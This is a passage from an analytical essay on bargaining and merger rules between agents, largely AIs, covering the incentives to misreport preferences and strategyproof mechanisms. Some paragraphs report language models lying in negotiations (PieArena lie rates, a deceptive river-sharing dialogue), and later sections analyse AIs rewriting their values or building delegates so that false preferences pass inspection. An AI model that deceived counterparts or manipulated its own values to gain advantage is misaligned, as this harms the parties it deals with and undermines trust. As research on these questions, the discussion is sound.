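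Typical gains seem to be smaller than the limits. Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper simulated markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, and tried 1,000 random lies in each. The best of these lies raised a buyer's utility by 15%, and in some markets none helped. But a random search will often miss the best possible lie, and these markets had many more buyers than a merger would.

The limits also depend on the buyers having fixed budgets. In *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016), the parties bring goods to trade, so a lie can reduce another party's income to zero. Suppose one party owns all the energy and wants energy and metal equally, with a utility of √(energy × metal). The other owns all the metal and wants little else, but it needs at least a trace of energy to make the metal useful. If the first party is honest, metal costs 25 times as much as energy, and the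 first party ends up with half the energy and 2% of the metal, for a utility of 0.1. If it claims to want only energy, the price of metal can fall to zero. The other party then can't afford any energy, so it has no use for the metal, and the liar gets everything, for a utility of 1.

Polak shows that the gain grows without limit as the partner's energy weight shrinks further. The example is extreme, and if both parties own some of both goods, the Cobb-Douglas limit of 1.445 applies again. But merging parties bring resources instead of budgets, and some may own nearly all of a particular resource.

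### Armstrong's exploitability argument

Stuart Armstrong (2013) concludes in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that a liar who knows everyone's preferences can force any outcome that the rule could accept under the Nash rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or his own Mutual Worth rule. For the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, that includes any outcome that leaves both parties better off than the default, however slightly. The liar only has to claim that every other such outcome is worse for it than the default.

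For example, suppose two parties can choose plan X, worth 5 to each, or plan Y, worth 1 to the honest party and 9 to the liar. They can also choose a lottery between the plans, and both get 0 if they disagree. With honest reports, the Nash rule picks X. If the liar claims that X is worth −30 to it, the rule picks Y. A milder claim, such as −10, would not be enough, because the rule would then pick a lottery with some chance of X, which the honest party prefers.

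It doesn't help to fix the default from outside, for instance by having neutral experts predict how a war would end. This settles what happens without a deal, but the liar still reports how much better or worse each deal would be than no deal.

Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* generalises the argument. An outcome is admissible if the rule would choose it for some possible partner of the honest party. A liar who knows the honest party's utility function can find its favourite admissible outcome and then pose as a partner for whom the rule would choose it. Armstrong concludes that all bargaining rules are "maximally vulnerable to lying".

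This argument is correct, but it doesn't contradict the limit of 1.5, because how much a liar can gain depends on which outcomes are admissible, and that depends on which reports the rule accepts. If the rule in the example refused any report that put a plan below the default, the liar could do no better than claim that X was worth exactly 0. The rule would then pick a lottery with a 3/8 chance of X and a 5/8 chance of Y. The honest party would expect 2.5 and the liar 7.5, which is exactly 1.5 times the 5 it would expect from reporting honestly. If the rule accepts a claim of −30, the liar gets 9 and the honest party gets 1.

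| What the parties decide | Reports the rule accepts | What the liar must know | The liar's best result under the Nash rule, with two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide one good | Concave, more is no worse | Nothing | The share of a linear claimant |
| How to divide several goods | Concave, more is no worse | The other party's preferences | At most 1.5 times its honest utility |
| Which of any set of plans to adopt | Anything, including "worse than no deal" | The other party's preferences | Its favourite plan among those the other prefers to no deal |

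When the parties are dividing goods, a rule can reasonably disallow a party's claim that it would prefer war to some outcome, because a party that doesn't want its share of the energy can leave it unused. Disallowing the claim is harder to justify when the parties are choosing between whole plans for the future, since a party might really prefer war to some of those plans. A merger is likely to involve both kinds of decision.

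Armstrong's liar also faces an honest partner. If both parties use the trick, each rejects the other's favourite plans, and they end up with the default unless one outcome is best for both. In the example, each then loses the 5 it would have got from plan X. When parties with concave utility divide a single good, mutual lying does far less damage and leads to an equal split. Armstrong suggests that parties could protect themselves by hiding their preferences, or by dealing with many partners at once so that no single lie works on all of them. Bob's choice between the two possible Alices suggests that hiding preferences reduces lying but does not end it.

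### Lying negotiators

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) studies how a liar could exploit a person who wants a fair deal. In its example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values each piece of fruit at $5. She values apples at $10 each and doesn't want oranges. The fair and efficient deal gives her two apples and him the rest, for $20 each. But if she claims to like all fruit equally, she can take the three apples, worth $30 to her, and leave him the oranges, worth $15 to him. He will think they have split the fruit evenly.

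They call this the "fixed-pie lie", because people often assume that the other side wants the same things they do. When the liar knows how the victim ranks the issues and every issue can be divided in the same way, copying that ranking is provably the best lie. Bob did nearly the same thing to Alice, under a different rule. Gratch and colleagues also suggest that the man could catch such a liar by offering to swap bundles, since a woman who truly liked all fruit equally wouldn't mind.

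They then asked 75 people recruited online to imagine a negotiation over fruit. Everyone received the same greedy offer, but the opponent's statements differed. When the opponent falsely claimed to share the participant's priorities, 88% accepted the offer. When the opponent stated its priorities honestly, 58% did, and when it revealed nothing, 56% did. The study shows that a lie can disguise a greedy offer, not that people prefer liars in general. The sample was small, and the participants had nothing at stake.

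*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example of similar behaviour in language models, in which two models play countries that share a river. The model instructed to deceive cares mainly about irrigation but claims that hydropower, the other country's top priority, matters most to it. Standard measures scored this deception low because the model phrased its claims cautiously and never openly contradicted itself. A measure based on how far the other side's beliefs had moved from the truth gave it a high score of 0.72.

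In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models negotiated over prices, jobs and licences in exercises from business-school courses. Another language model judged when they lied, which gave lie rates of about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the gains, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference, but this is a correlation and the lies may not have caused the gains. Lying was often more common when only a price was at stake. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when the parties had several issues to trade and 50% when they had one. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because haggling over a price relies on claims that nobody can check, such as those about costs, urgency and outside offers. Many of these lies were therefore about circumstances and fallbacks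 rather than the model's preferences.

Information about the other side's preferences helped language models less than Armstrong's argument might suggest. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave some models information about what their opponents valued. The models used this information accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. They often conceded what the opponent wanted without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements.

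The models in *PieArena* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may bargain better. In all these experiments, the parties also had to persuade each other to accept a deal. A merger that applies a fixed rule to written reports requires no persuasion, so a party in Bob's position could work out its best lie with a few lines of algebra.

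## Rules that make exaggeration useless, and what they cost

The parties could adopt a rule under which no one gains by lying, instead of trying to catch lies. Most such rules require less information, such as a favourite outcome or an ideal budget. Another kind requires full preferences but cancels any gain from lying.

Alice values all the energy at 9 and all the metal at 1, while Bob values them at 6 and 4, and both have linear utility. Under the Nash rule, honest reports give Alice a utility of 7.5 and Bob 5, but Bob can raise his to 6.63 by reporting tastes like Alice's.

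### A lottery over who decides

The simplest rule draws one party at random, with odds proportional to strength, and lets it choose the outcome. A party with 60% of the strength wins 60% of the time. Exaggerating intensity can't help, because each party reports only its favourite outcome and no report changes the odds. A false report only matters if the party wins, and then it gets an outcome it likes less.

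If Alice and Bob are equally strong, each has an even chance of owning everything, which is worth 5 to each. Giving Alice two thirds of the energy and Bob everything else, without a draw, would be worth 6 to each.

*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) criticises such lotteries for having large variance and missing good compromises. Suppose each party values its own favourite plan at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third plan at 0.9. The lottery never selects the third plan, so each party expects 0.5 instead of 0.9. The variance also hurts parties with diminishing returns, which would accept much less than half of the stock to avoid the draw. The lottery does much less harm when the parties have all-or-nothing goals, as with the two AIs that each needed 90% of the universe.

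The winner may have many favourite outcomes. If it wants only 1% of the stock, the loser should get the other 99%. The rule can allow this by letting the loser choose among the winner's favourites. This works well for two parties dividing one good, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) proves that once parties can be indifferent between outcomes, no general version of the equal lottery is both efficient and safe from lying.

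*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies a variant that does find compromises. Each party sorts the outcomes into those it likes and those it dislikes, and controls an equal share of the probability. The rule puts each party's share on whichever of its liked outcomes the most parties like. If both parties in the example above like the third plan, it gets all the probability. No party can gain by lying, but only because the model assumes that a party likes all its liked outcomes equally.

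When parties may report any utility function over a finite list of outcomes, only lotteries over who decides both prevent profitable lies and satisfy a weak unanimity condition. This theorem by Aanund Hylland, which Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) prove in a new way in *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, places a general limit on improving the lottery. The rules below avoid this limit by restricting the preferences that parties may have, or by relying on what the parties know about each other.

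### Division followed by trade

The parties could also divide every resource in proportion to their strength and then trade. Nobody reports a utility function, so nobody can get a larger starting share by exaggerating their preferences.

Alice and Bob each start with half of the energy and half of the metal, worth 5 to each. Alice cares little about metal, so she would sell her half for anything above 1/18 of the energy. Bob would pay up to 1/3. Any price between these makes both better off:

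| Energy Bob pays for Alice's metal | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/18 | 5.00 | 6.67 |
| 1/6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1/3 | 7.50 | 5.00 |

The parties can still bluff about how much energy to trade. If Alice insists on 0.3 units and Bob refuses to give more than 0.1, they make no trade and each keeps a bundle worth 5. A bluff can therefore win a party more of the gains from trade, or destroy those gains, but it can't take away what the other party started with.

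Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that groups with different values will still have reasons to trade in a very advanced society. Some may want habitable planets and others beautiful regions of space. Some may care about our own solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are. They may also differ in patience or in their attitude to risks that no technology can remove.

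The same essay warns that threats could undo these gains. If one party cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. This gives a party some reason not to exaggerate, because others can learn what to threaten from what it claims to care about strongly.

Division also works badly for decisions that concern everyone at once. The parties can't split a decision about whether to build a shared defence system, for example, and trade can't fix this.

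### Partial Allocation

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, keep the Nash rule but remove the reward for lying. Their Partial Allocation mechanism asks for full preferences and finds the division with the highest Nash product, taking no deal as worth 0 to everyone. It then lets each party keep only a fraction of its share and discards the rest. For equally strong parties, party i keeps the fraction

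fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities when i takes part) / (product of the others' utilities if i were absent).

The more a party's presence costs the others, the less it keeps. With two parties, the other would get everything if the first were absent. At the honest Nash outcome, Bob's utility is 5, and owning everything would be worth 10 to him, so Alice keeps 5/10 of her share. Alice's utility is 7.5 out of a possible 10, so Bob keeps 3/4 of his. Their final utilities are

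- Alice: 7.5 × 1/2 = 3.75
- Bob: 5 × 3/4 = 3.75

A party's final utility is its true utility from its Nash share multiplied by the fraction it keeps. This equals the Nash product, calculated with that party's true utility and the others' reports, divided by a number the party can't affect. An honest report makes the rule choose the division that maximises this product, so no other report can leave the party better off. If Bob claims values of 8.9 and 1.1, his Nash share is worth 6.63 to him instead of 5. But Alice's utility falls to 5.06, so he keeps only 51% of that share and ends up with a utility of 3.35.

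Cole and colleagues also prove that every party keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its utility at the Nash outcome. The argument starts from a property of that outcome: moving to any other division can't produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Suppose we remove party i and divide everything among the others. Party i loses 100%, so the others' gains add up to at most 100%. If the other parties gain by proportions d₁, d₂ and so on, party i keeps

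1 / [(1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) …].

For a fixed total gain, the denominator is largest when everyone gains equally. With n parties, each of the others then gains 1/(n − 1), so party i keeps at least

1 / (1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.

This fraction is 1/2 for two parties, 0.44 for three and 0.39 for ten, and it approaches 1/e as the number of parties grows. The worst case is when everyone wants the same single good. Two parties would then each get a quarter of it, and the other half would go to no one.

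The rule can also give the parties unequal strengths, but these must come from a source other than the parties, because each would overstate its own. If the strengths are split 60–40, the stronger party keeps at least 54% of its Nash utility and the weaker at least 46%.

Alice and Bob would be better off splitting both goods evenly, which would give each a utility of 5, than using Partial Allocation, which wastes 46% of the energy and a quarter of the metal. Partial Allocation does much better when the parties want different things. If Bob valued energy at 1 and metal at 9, each would get 90% of their favourite good and have a utility of 8.1.

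Two parties can therefore combine the rules. Suppose we measure each party's utility as a fraction of what owning everything would be worth to it. Partial Allocation gives both parties the same fraction, the product of their two fractions at the Nash outcome. Alice and Bob each get 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 under this rule and 0.5 under an even split. The parties always agree on which outcome is better, so they can calculate both and adopt the better one without creating a reason to lie. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a similar two-party rule by Cole and colleagues, called MAX, which runs Partial Allocation alongside another rule and keeps the outcome with the higher total welfare. A combination of this kind always achieves at least two thirds of the highest possible total, measured in these fractions.

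Cole and colleagues prove that no rule under which honesty is always best can guarantee two parties more than 3/4 of their Nash utilities when they divide several goods, and the limit falls towards 1/2 as the number of parties grows. In their proof, each party has a different favourite item, which it values about as much as all the small items together. Under the Nash division, two honest parties would each get their favourite and half of the small items. But a party that claimed to value every item equally would get its favourite and nearly all the small items, worth a third more to it. To make this lie useless, a rule must give anyone who makes that claim less than their Nash share, even when the claim is true.

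Another of their rules, Strong Demand Matching, wastes less in Alice and Bob's case. Each party has $1 and must spend it all on one good. Both goods start at $1 per unit. Both parties want energy, so its price rises to $1.50, at which point Bob is just as happy to buy metal. Alice gets two thirds of the energy, worth 6 to her, and Bob gets all the metal, worth 4 to him. The rest of the energy is wasted. Cole and colleagues designed this rule for cases with many more parties than goods, such as Czechoslovakia's privatisation auctions in the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

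Partial Allocation also requires knowing how a party's utility falls when it loses part of its share. If half a bundle is worth half as much, discarding half of it halves the party's utility. If utility is the square root of resources, the rule must discard three quarters to halve it. Cole and colleagues assume this relationship is known, so their proof doesn't cover false claims about satiation. A lottery would fix this by letting a party keep its whole share with probability f and otherwise get nothing, instead of keeping a fraction f of it. This multiplies the party's expected utility by f whatever the shape of its utility function.

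A merged agent would have to leave the discarded resources unused, even though every party would gain by recovering them. If the parties expected to divide the resources later, they would again have a reason to lie. Parties that share a form of money could use payments instead, since Cole and colleagues show that the discarded shares serve the same purpose as the fees in an auction where each bidder pays for the losses it causes others.

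### Offers and counter-offers

The two-party rule in *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) avoids reports altogether. It scores each outcome for each party by the share of all possible outcomes that are no better for that party. If 70% are no better than outcome x, then x scores 0.7. Rescaling or bending a utility function without changing its ranking of outcomes leaves these scores the same. The compromise is the outcome that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible.

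The parties reach it by playing a short game called the multimatum:

1. The first party offers a set of outcomes.
2. The second party either picks one of them, which ends the game, or rejects the offer and proposes another set that is at least as large.
3. If the second party has made a counter-offer, the first must pick an outcome from it.

Suppose two parties must choose a number between 0 and 1, and the first wants 0 while the second wants 1. If the first offers the numbers from 0 to 0.3, the second can reply with those from 0.7 to 1, and the first can then do no better than 0.7. If the first offers the numbers from 0 to 0.5, the second can do no better than 0.5, whether it accepts or replies. A larger offer would let the second choose a number above 0.5. The first therefore offers half of the range, and they settle on 0.5.

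Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the game always leads to the compromise if both parties play well. Nobody has to collect or check their preferences. We can treat each division of energy and metal between Alice and Bob as a point in a square, with all points equally likely. The compromise then gives Alice 69% of the energy and Bob the rest of the energy and all the metal, which scores 0.64 for each. Their utilities are 6.25 and 5.83, and nothing goes to waste.

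| Rule, with equal strength | Alice | Bob | Goods wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over who decides | 5.00 | 5.00 | none |
| Equal division, then trade | 5.00 to 7.50 | 6.67 to 5.00 | none |
| Partial Allocation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 46% of energy, 25% of metal |
| Strong Demand Matching | 6.00 | 4.00 | 33% of energy |
| Multimatum | 6.25 | 5.83 | none |

The multimatum looks best here, but the result depends on the parties knowing each other's preferences. Bob's old lie, that he shares Alice's tastes, still works if he tells it before the game starts. If Alice believes him, she expects a pure conflict, and her best offer is the set of divisions worth at least 5 to her, which is half of all divisions. Bob then picks the one that gives him all the metal and 4/9 of the energy, worth 6.67 to him.

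The parties must also agree on what counts as a random outcome. Echenique and Núñez show that changing how likely each outcome is can make any efficient outcome the compromise, provided it is neither party's favourite. In one of their examples, two parties choose a site for a shared facility in a rectangular area. One party's ideal site is on the edge, so only half of the circle around it lies inside the area. To equalise the scores, the compromise must be about 1.4 times as far from that party's ideal site as from the other's, a ratio set by the shape of the area.

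Claims about intensity can also matter again if the outcomes include lotteries, because a party's ranking of lotteries depends on its utility numbers. Suppose two parties choose the probability of each of three plans. Each values its favourite at 1 and the other's favourite at 0. The third plan is worth 0.1 to the first party and 0.4 to the second. The compromise gives the third plan no chance, but it gives the second party's favourite a 55% chance because that party likes the third plan more. A party could therefore gain by convincing its rival that it likes the third plan more than it does.

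### Shared budgets

Sometimes the parties have to agree on one shared budget. In *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) study rules in which each party reports only its ideal split between projects. They assume that a party's utility depends on the project that falls proportionally furthest short of its ideal share. If a party wants 80% for research and 20% for defence, and they get 60% and 20%, its utility is 60/80 = 0.75. Every party's utility is 1 at its ideal split, so no party can inflate the scale of its utilities.

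With these preferences, parties can't gain by lying under the Nash rule, even if they act as a group. Suppose one party's ideal is 80% for research and 20% for defence, and another's is 80% for research and 20% for art. The Nash rule gives research 67% and the other two projects 17% each, so both parties have a utility of 0.83. If the first party asks for 30% for defence and 70% for research, defence gets 26% but research drops to 60%, and the party's true utility falls to 0.74. If it asks for only 10% for defence, defence drops to 8% and the party's true utility falls to 0.41. The party's utility depends on the project that is worst funded relative to its ideal, so a gain on one project can't make up for a loss on another.

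With two parties and two projects, the rule amounts to giving each project the median of 50% and the two shares the parties propose for it. If one party wants 60% for research and the other wants 80%, research gets 60%, the median of 50, 60 and 80. It would still get 60% if the second party asked for 100%.

Brandt and colleagues prove that the Nash rule is the only continuous rule that is safe from group lying and gives every group of parties influence in proportion to its size. But this result depends on how the parties judge budgets. If each party instead adds up how far every project's funding is from its ideal, no rule for at least three parties and three projects can be efficient, safe from lying, and fair in a basic sense. This fairness condition requires that when each party wants the whole budget to go to a single project, each project's funding is proportional to the number of parties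 that want it. The impossibility also holds if parties care only about the largest gap between a project's funding and their ideal.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin found that the Nash rule also rewards lying when parties simply like or dislike each outcome, even if a party can't benefit from outcomes it claims to dislike. So the budget rule suits parties that need several things in fixed proportions. Under that rule, a party willing to swap research for defence would have to report preferences it doesn't have.

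### What honest intensity claims are worth

Most of these rules protect the parties by ignoring how strongly they want things. The resulting loss in total utility depends mainly on whether one party is much easier to satisfy than the other. The table compares an even split of one good with the division that maximises the sum of honestly reported utilities on a zero-to-one scale.

| Parties' true utilities | Total from an even split | Highest possible total |
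|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| √x and √x | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| √x and linear | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Sated by 1% and linear | 1.50 | 1.99 |

In the first three cases, the parties lose little or nothing by not reporting intensity, but in the last, honest information is worth almost half the stock to the linear party. Forethought gives an example of the last case on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy we can reach, both get nearly everything they want.

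Now suppose the party that needs only 1% claims to have linear utility. Under the Nash rule, an honest report gives it 1% and its partner 99%, while the false report gives each 50%. The liar gains nothing, because 1% already satisfied it fully, and its partner loses almost half of its share. This lie should be easy to prevent. A tiny charge for each unit claimed would make honesty the better choice, and so would a rule that returns unused resources to the other party.

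A party that is almost sated is more troublesome. Suppose it gets 99.9% of its possible utility from the first 1% of the stock, and the remaining 0.1% comes evenly from the rest. If it reports honestly, the Nash outcome still gives it only 1% of the stock. By claiming linear utility, it raises its own utility by 0.05% and again lowers its partner's by almost half. Since it gains by lying, a small charge may not stop it.

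Rules that ignore intensity can do the same damage even when nobody lies. A party almost sated by 1% of the stock still prefers more, so the multimatum gives it half. If it wins a lottery over who decides, it takes everything. If the stock were divided evenly, it would keep the 49% it barely needs unless its partner had something else to trade for it.

The version of Partial Allocation in which parties keep their shares with a certain probability performs best here. If both parties are honest, each ends up with about 99% of its greatest possible utility. If the almost sated party claims to have linear utility, it keeps its larger share only half the time, so its utility falls to about 50%. The rule wasted much of Alice and Bob's energy, but it wastes almost nothing when the parties' wants are easy to reconcile.

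Two parties with linear utilities have less to gain from honesty. Forethought thinks they are unlikely to achieve much more by compromising than by keeping their own resources. Similar values can shrink the gains from compromise further. For example, two groups that care about worship but follow different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with environmentalists.

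The exception is what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", which serves both parties at once. If one party wants beings to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise, they could create beings that are both. Suppose each party values a hybrid being 90% as much as its own ideal. If they use all their resources for hybrids, each has a utility of 0.90, compared with 0.50 from an even split.

Under the Nash rule, however, one party can claim that hybrids are worth only 11% of its ideal. The rule then gives 56% of the resources to hybrids and the rest to that party's own ideal. The liar's true utility rises to 0.94 and its partner's falls to 0.51. Partial Allocation can't easily prevent this lie, because both parties benefit from the same beings and the rule can't take them away from only one party.

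## Changing one's preferences when they can be inspected

The lies described so far work only because the parties can't see each other's preferences. Two AIs might prevent such lies by letting each other read their code. If each AI's code contains its utility function in readable form, the parties can apply their rule to those functions directly and ignore what anyone claims. But a party that would have gained by claiming certain preferences may still gain by having them. An AI might rewrite its own values, or build another AI with different values and send that one to the merger.

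### From false claims to real changes

Suppose two people each build an AI to bargain for them. One owner would like 6 units of some good to exist, and the other would like none. If the AIs settle halfway between the amounts they prefer, the first owner gets 3 units by building an AI that shares their preferences, but gets the full 6 by building one that prefers 12. The second AI would pass any inspection of its preferences, because it really does prefer 12.

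If the AIs couldn't read each other's values, the owner would do better with an AI that shared the owner's preferences and lied about them, since it could stop lying as soon as the lie no longer helped. By contrast, an AI that really wants 12 units will take all 12 if the other side turns out not to mind.

Scanning the owners' brains instead of their AIs' code would defeat this trick. But if people could also rewrite their own preferences, an owner could decide to want 12 units. That owner would then be disappointed with 6 units, which would have delighted them before the change.

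If the rule and the other parties' preferences stay the same, a party can't gain more by changing its preferences than by lying about them, because it could have claimed any preferences it can adopt. A rule that makes lying useless, such as a lottery over who decides, therefore also makes it useless to change preferences strategically. Under other rules, the preferences worth adopting are the ones that would have been worth claiming falsely. In score voting, for example, voters who can't misreport would often gain by coming to either love or hate each option. Some political outrage may work like this.

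Under the Mutual Worth rule, a linear party that could once get 1.9 of 2 units by claiming to be sated at that amount would now have to become an agent that really wants no more. A commenter on *Gains from trade* expected that if everyone had to use this rule, parties would reshape their utility functions to attract transfers and seek out partners who would have to transfer resources to them. The commenter expected these efforts to use up a growing share of all resources.

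A rule can also discourage parties from becoming more cooperative. Suppose two parties plan to merge by averaging their utility functions, and the first has already rewritten itself to care about the second's goals as much as its own. The average then gives the first party's original goals a weight of 25% and the second's 75%. If the first had stayed selfish until the merger, its goals would have had a weight of 50%. We could defend the 25% weight because the first party now really wants the second's goals to succeed, but any party that foresees such a merger has a reason not to start caring about others until afterward.

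### Judging the change by the original preferences

A party decides whether to change its preferences before they change, so it judges the result by its original ones. Under the Nash rule, the best lie about a single divisible good is to claim linear utility, so the best change is to adopt linear utility. The table shows the effect on three parties, each dividing one unit with a partner whose utility is linear.

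| Original utility function | Share if unchanged | Share after turning linear | Original utility if unchanged | Original utility after turning linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Linear, sated at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The √x party gains 22%. The sated party takes another 0.2 units from its partner but gains nothing, because it already had everything it wanted. Even a tiny downside to rewriting its preferences should deter it.

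After changing its preferences, the √x party gets 50% of its maximum possible utility by its new standard, down from 58% by its old standard before the change. A party that cared how satisfied its future self would be might decide against the change, despite the gain.

### Sending a delegate

A party can also keep its own values and give the false ones to a delegate. Economists call this strategic delegation, and Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, gives a simple model. A principal and another party divide a dollar under the Nash rule. Both get nothing if they disagree, so each would normally get 50 cents. The principal hires an agent to bargain instead, and offers the agent a fraction α of whatever the principal's side wins, or a bonus of β if the talks fail. If the principal's side wins x, the rule maximises

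(αx − β)(1 − x), which gives x = (α + β) / (2α).

If the agent gets 10% of the winnings and no bonus for failed talks, the principal's side still wins 50 cents. A bonus of 5 cents raises this to 75 cents, and a bonus of 10 cents raises it to the whole dollar, of which the principal keeps 90 cents. Nobody pays the bonus, because the talks succeed. If the bonus were above 10 cents, the agent would prefer the talks to fail.

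This agent really has a good fallback, so it doesn't have to lie about having one. For this to work, the other party must be able to see the contract and believe that the principal won't change it. In *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, which uses a later version of the model, Kirstein (2024) notes that the agent's bargaining skills don't affect the best contract.

The other party could hire the same kind of agent. If both agents had bonuses as large as their fractions of the dollar, each would need the whole dollar before it gained anything by agreeing. The talks would fail, and each principal would get nothing and owe its agent a bonus.

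Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studies two nations that both delegate their bargaining. Each nation divides one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. In one example, each leader's utility is total spending on the public good plus 0.2 times the logarithm of their own nation's private spending. The leaders can bargain in person or send citizens who care more about the private good, and the Nash bargaining rule determines the deal.

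| Who bargains | Weight on private spending | Each nation's spending on the public good | Each leader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20 | 80% | 1.278 |
| The leaders | 0.20 | 90% | 1.340 |
| Agents who only bargain | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Agents who also decide what to spend if talks fail | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

If only one leader sends an agent with a weight of 0.28, that leader's utility rises from 1.340 to about 1.355 and the other's falls to about 1.316. If both do it, both lose, and they lose more if the agents also decide what to spend after negotiations break down. An agent who cares less about the public good would then contribute less to it, which makes a breakdown worse for the other nation and weakens that nation's bargaining position. Both leaders try to exploit this and end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

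An AI that rewrites itself is like the more powerful kind of agent, because nobody with its original values is left to take over if the merger talks fail. In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, another model of delegation by both sides, Jones finds that both parties delegate unless their tastes are identical, and that both often lose.

The order in which parties change their preferences can also matter, since Gómez found an advantage to committing first when parties may have convex utility functions. A party can easily withdraw a report of its preferences, but an AI that has rewritten its own preferences may no longer want to change them back. Parties might therefore race to change theirs first.

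Experiments give mixed evidence about how people use delegates. Schotter and colleagues (2000) found in *Bargaining through agents* that bargaining was substantially less efficient through agents than between principals. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used an ultimatum game in *Strategic Delegation*, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got more when they used a delegate, although they didn't use the delegate to commit themselves to anything. Responders got less when they delegated unobserved, because people expected responders' delegates to be more willing to accept tough offers.

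A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), describes an experiment in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed. It also cites studies in which delegation led to more selfishness and even cheating. So people don't always choose the tough delegates the models predict, though an AI that could calculate the best delegate might choose them more often.

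A delegate's values may also differ from those its principal intended. *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993) models Nash bargaining on the assumption that principals can't convey their instructions perfectly, and finds that their agents sometimes fail to agree. Developers can't yet give a trained AI exactly the values they choose, so AI delegates could also fail to agree.

### The lasting cost of false values

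If a delegate wins some galaxies and hands them to its owner, the owner can use them as it likes, and the delegate's false values do no further harm. But in a full merger, the successor keeps the false values. *Gains from trade* describes a merger as giving each party's utility function access to all of the other party's decisions. A party that changed its preferences to get better terms has changed how the successor will make all those decisions on its behalf.

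Suppose the √x party adopts linear utility and its successor manages its half of the stock separately. A risky project would double that half with a probability of 51% and otherwise destroy it. The successor accepts because the expected amount rises from 0.50 to 0.51. But under the party's original preferences, expected utility falls from 0.71 to 0.51, below the 0.58 it would have had without changing. If the successor might face one such project, the change benefits the party by its original preferences only when the chance of facing the project is below about 66%.

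A smaller change is less risky. If the party's utility becomes x to the power 0.6, its share rises from 33% to 37.5%, and its utility under its original preferences rises from 0.58 to 0.61. Under those preferences, the party would accept a project that might double its share only if the chance of success was at least 71%. Under the new ones, the threshold falls to 66%. The worst project that the successor would wrongly accept lowers the party's expected utility, measured by its original preferences, by about 7%, compared with 29% if the party had become fully linear.

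Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) reach a very general version of this result in *What to maximize if you must*. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player. A slight distortion moves the player's choices only slightly away from the best ones, which barely lowers the player's payoff, while the other players' reactions may raise it noticeably.

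Adopting false tastes can do even more harm than adopting a false attitude to risk. Under the Nash rule, Bob could raise his utility from 5 to 6.63 by claiming values of 8.9 for energy and 1.1 for metal instead of his true 6 and 4. Suppose he adopts those values, and an outsider then offers him 0.2 units of energy for his unit of metal. By his new values, he would gain 1.78 and lose 1.1, so he accepts. By his original values, his utility falls from 6.63 to 3.83.

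A change of scale has no such drawback, because it doesn't alter any of the AI's choices. Inspection doesn't prevent this exaggeration, because the inflated numbers really are in the code, so the parties still need a rule that cancels or normalises scale. An AI with feelings might also be able to make them more intense, but it would then be a real utility monster.

### Using earlier preferences

The parties could try to remove the reward for changing their preferences by applying their rule to those each held before foreseeing a merger. A commenter on *Gains from trade* suggests something similar for resources, which is to fix the Mutual Worth rule's default point before anyone offers Alice a gift, so that she could safely accept it even if it left Carol slightly richer.

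For preferences, this requires a date before which the party had no reason to exaggerate. The date may be hard to find, because a party can expect some preferences to be rewarded before it knows whom it will merge with. An AI that learned about bargaining during its training may have known this for as long as it has had any preferences. The parties also need a reliable record of what each wanted on that date. If one of them didn't exist yet, they could use its makers' preferences, but those may be quite different from its own.

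Another difficulty is that parties sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a merged agent that followed their old preferences would pursue goals they had given up. One solution is to use the old preferences to decide how much each party gets and the current ones to decide how the merged agent uses each share. The √x party would then get a third of the stock whether or not its utility became linear. This works well for resources the parties can divide, but less well if they must choose a single plan for everyone.

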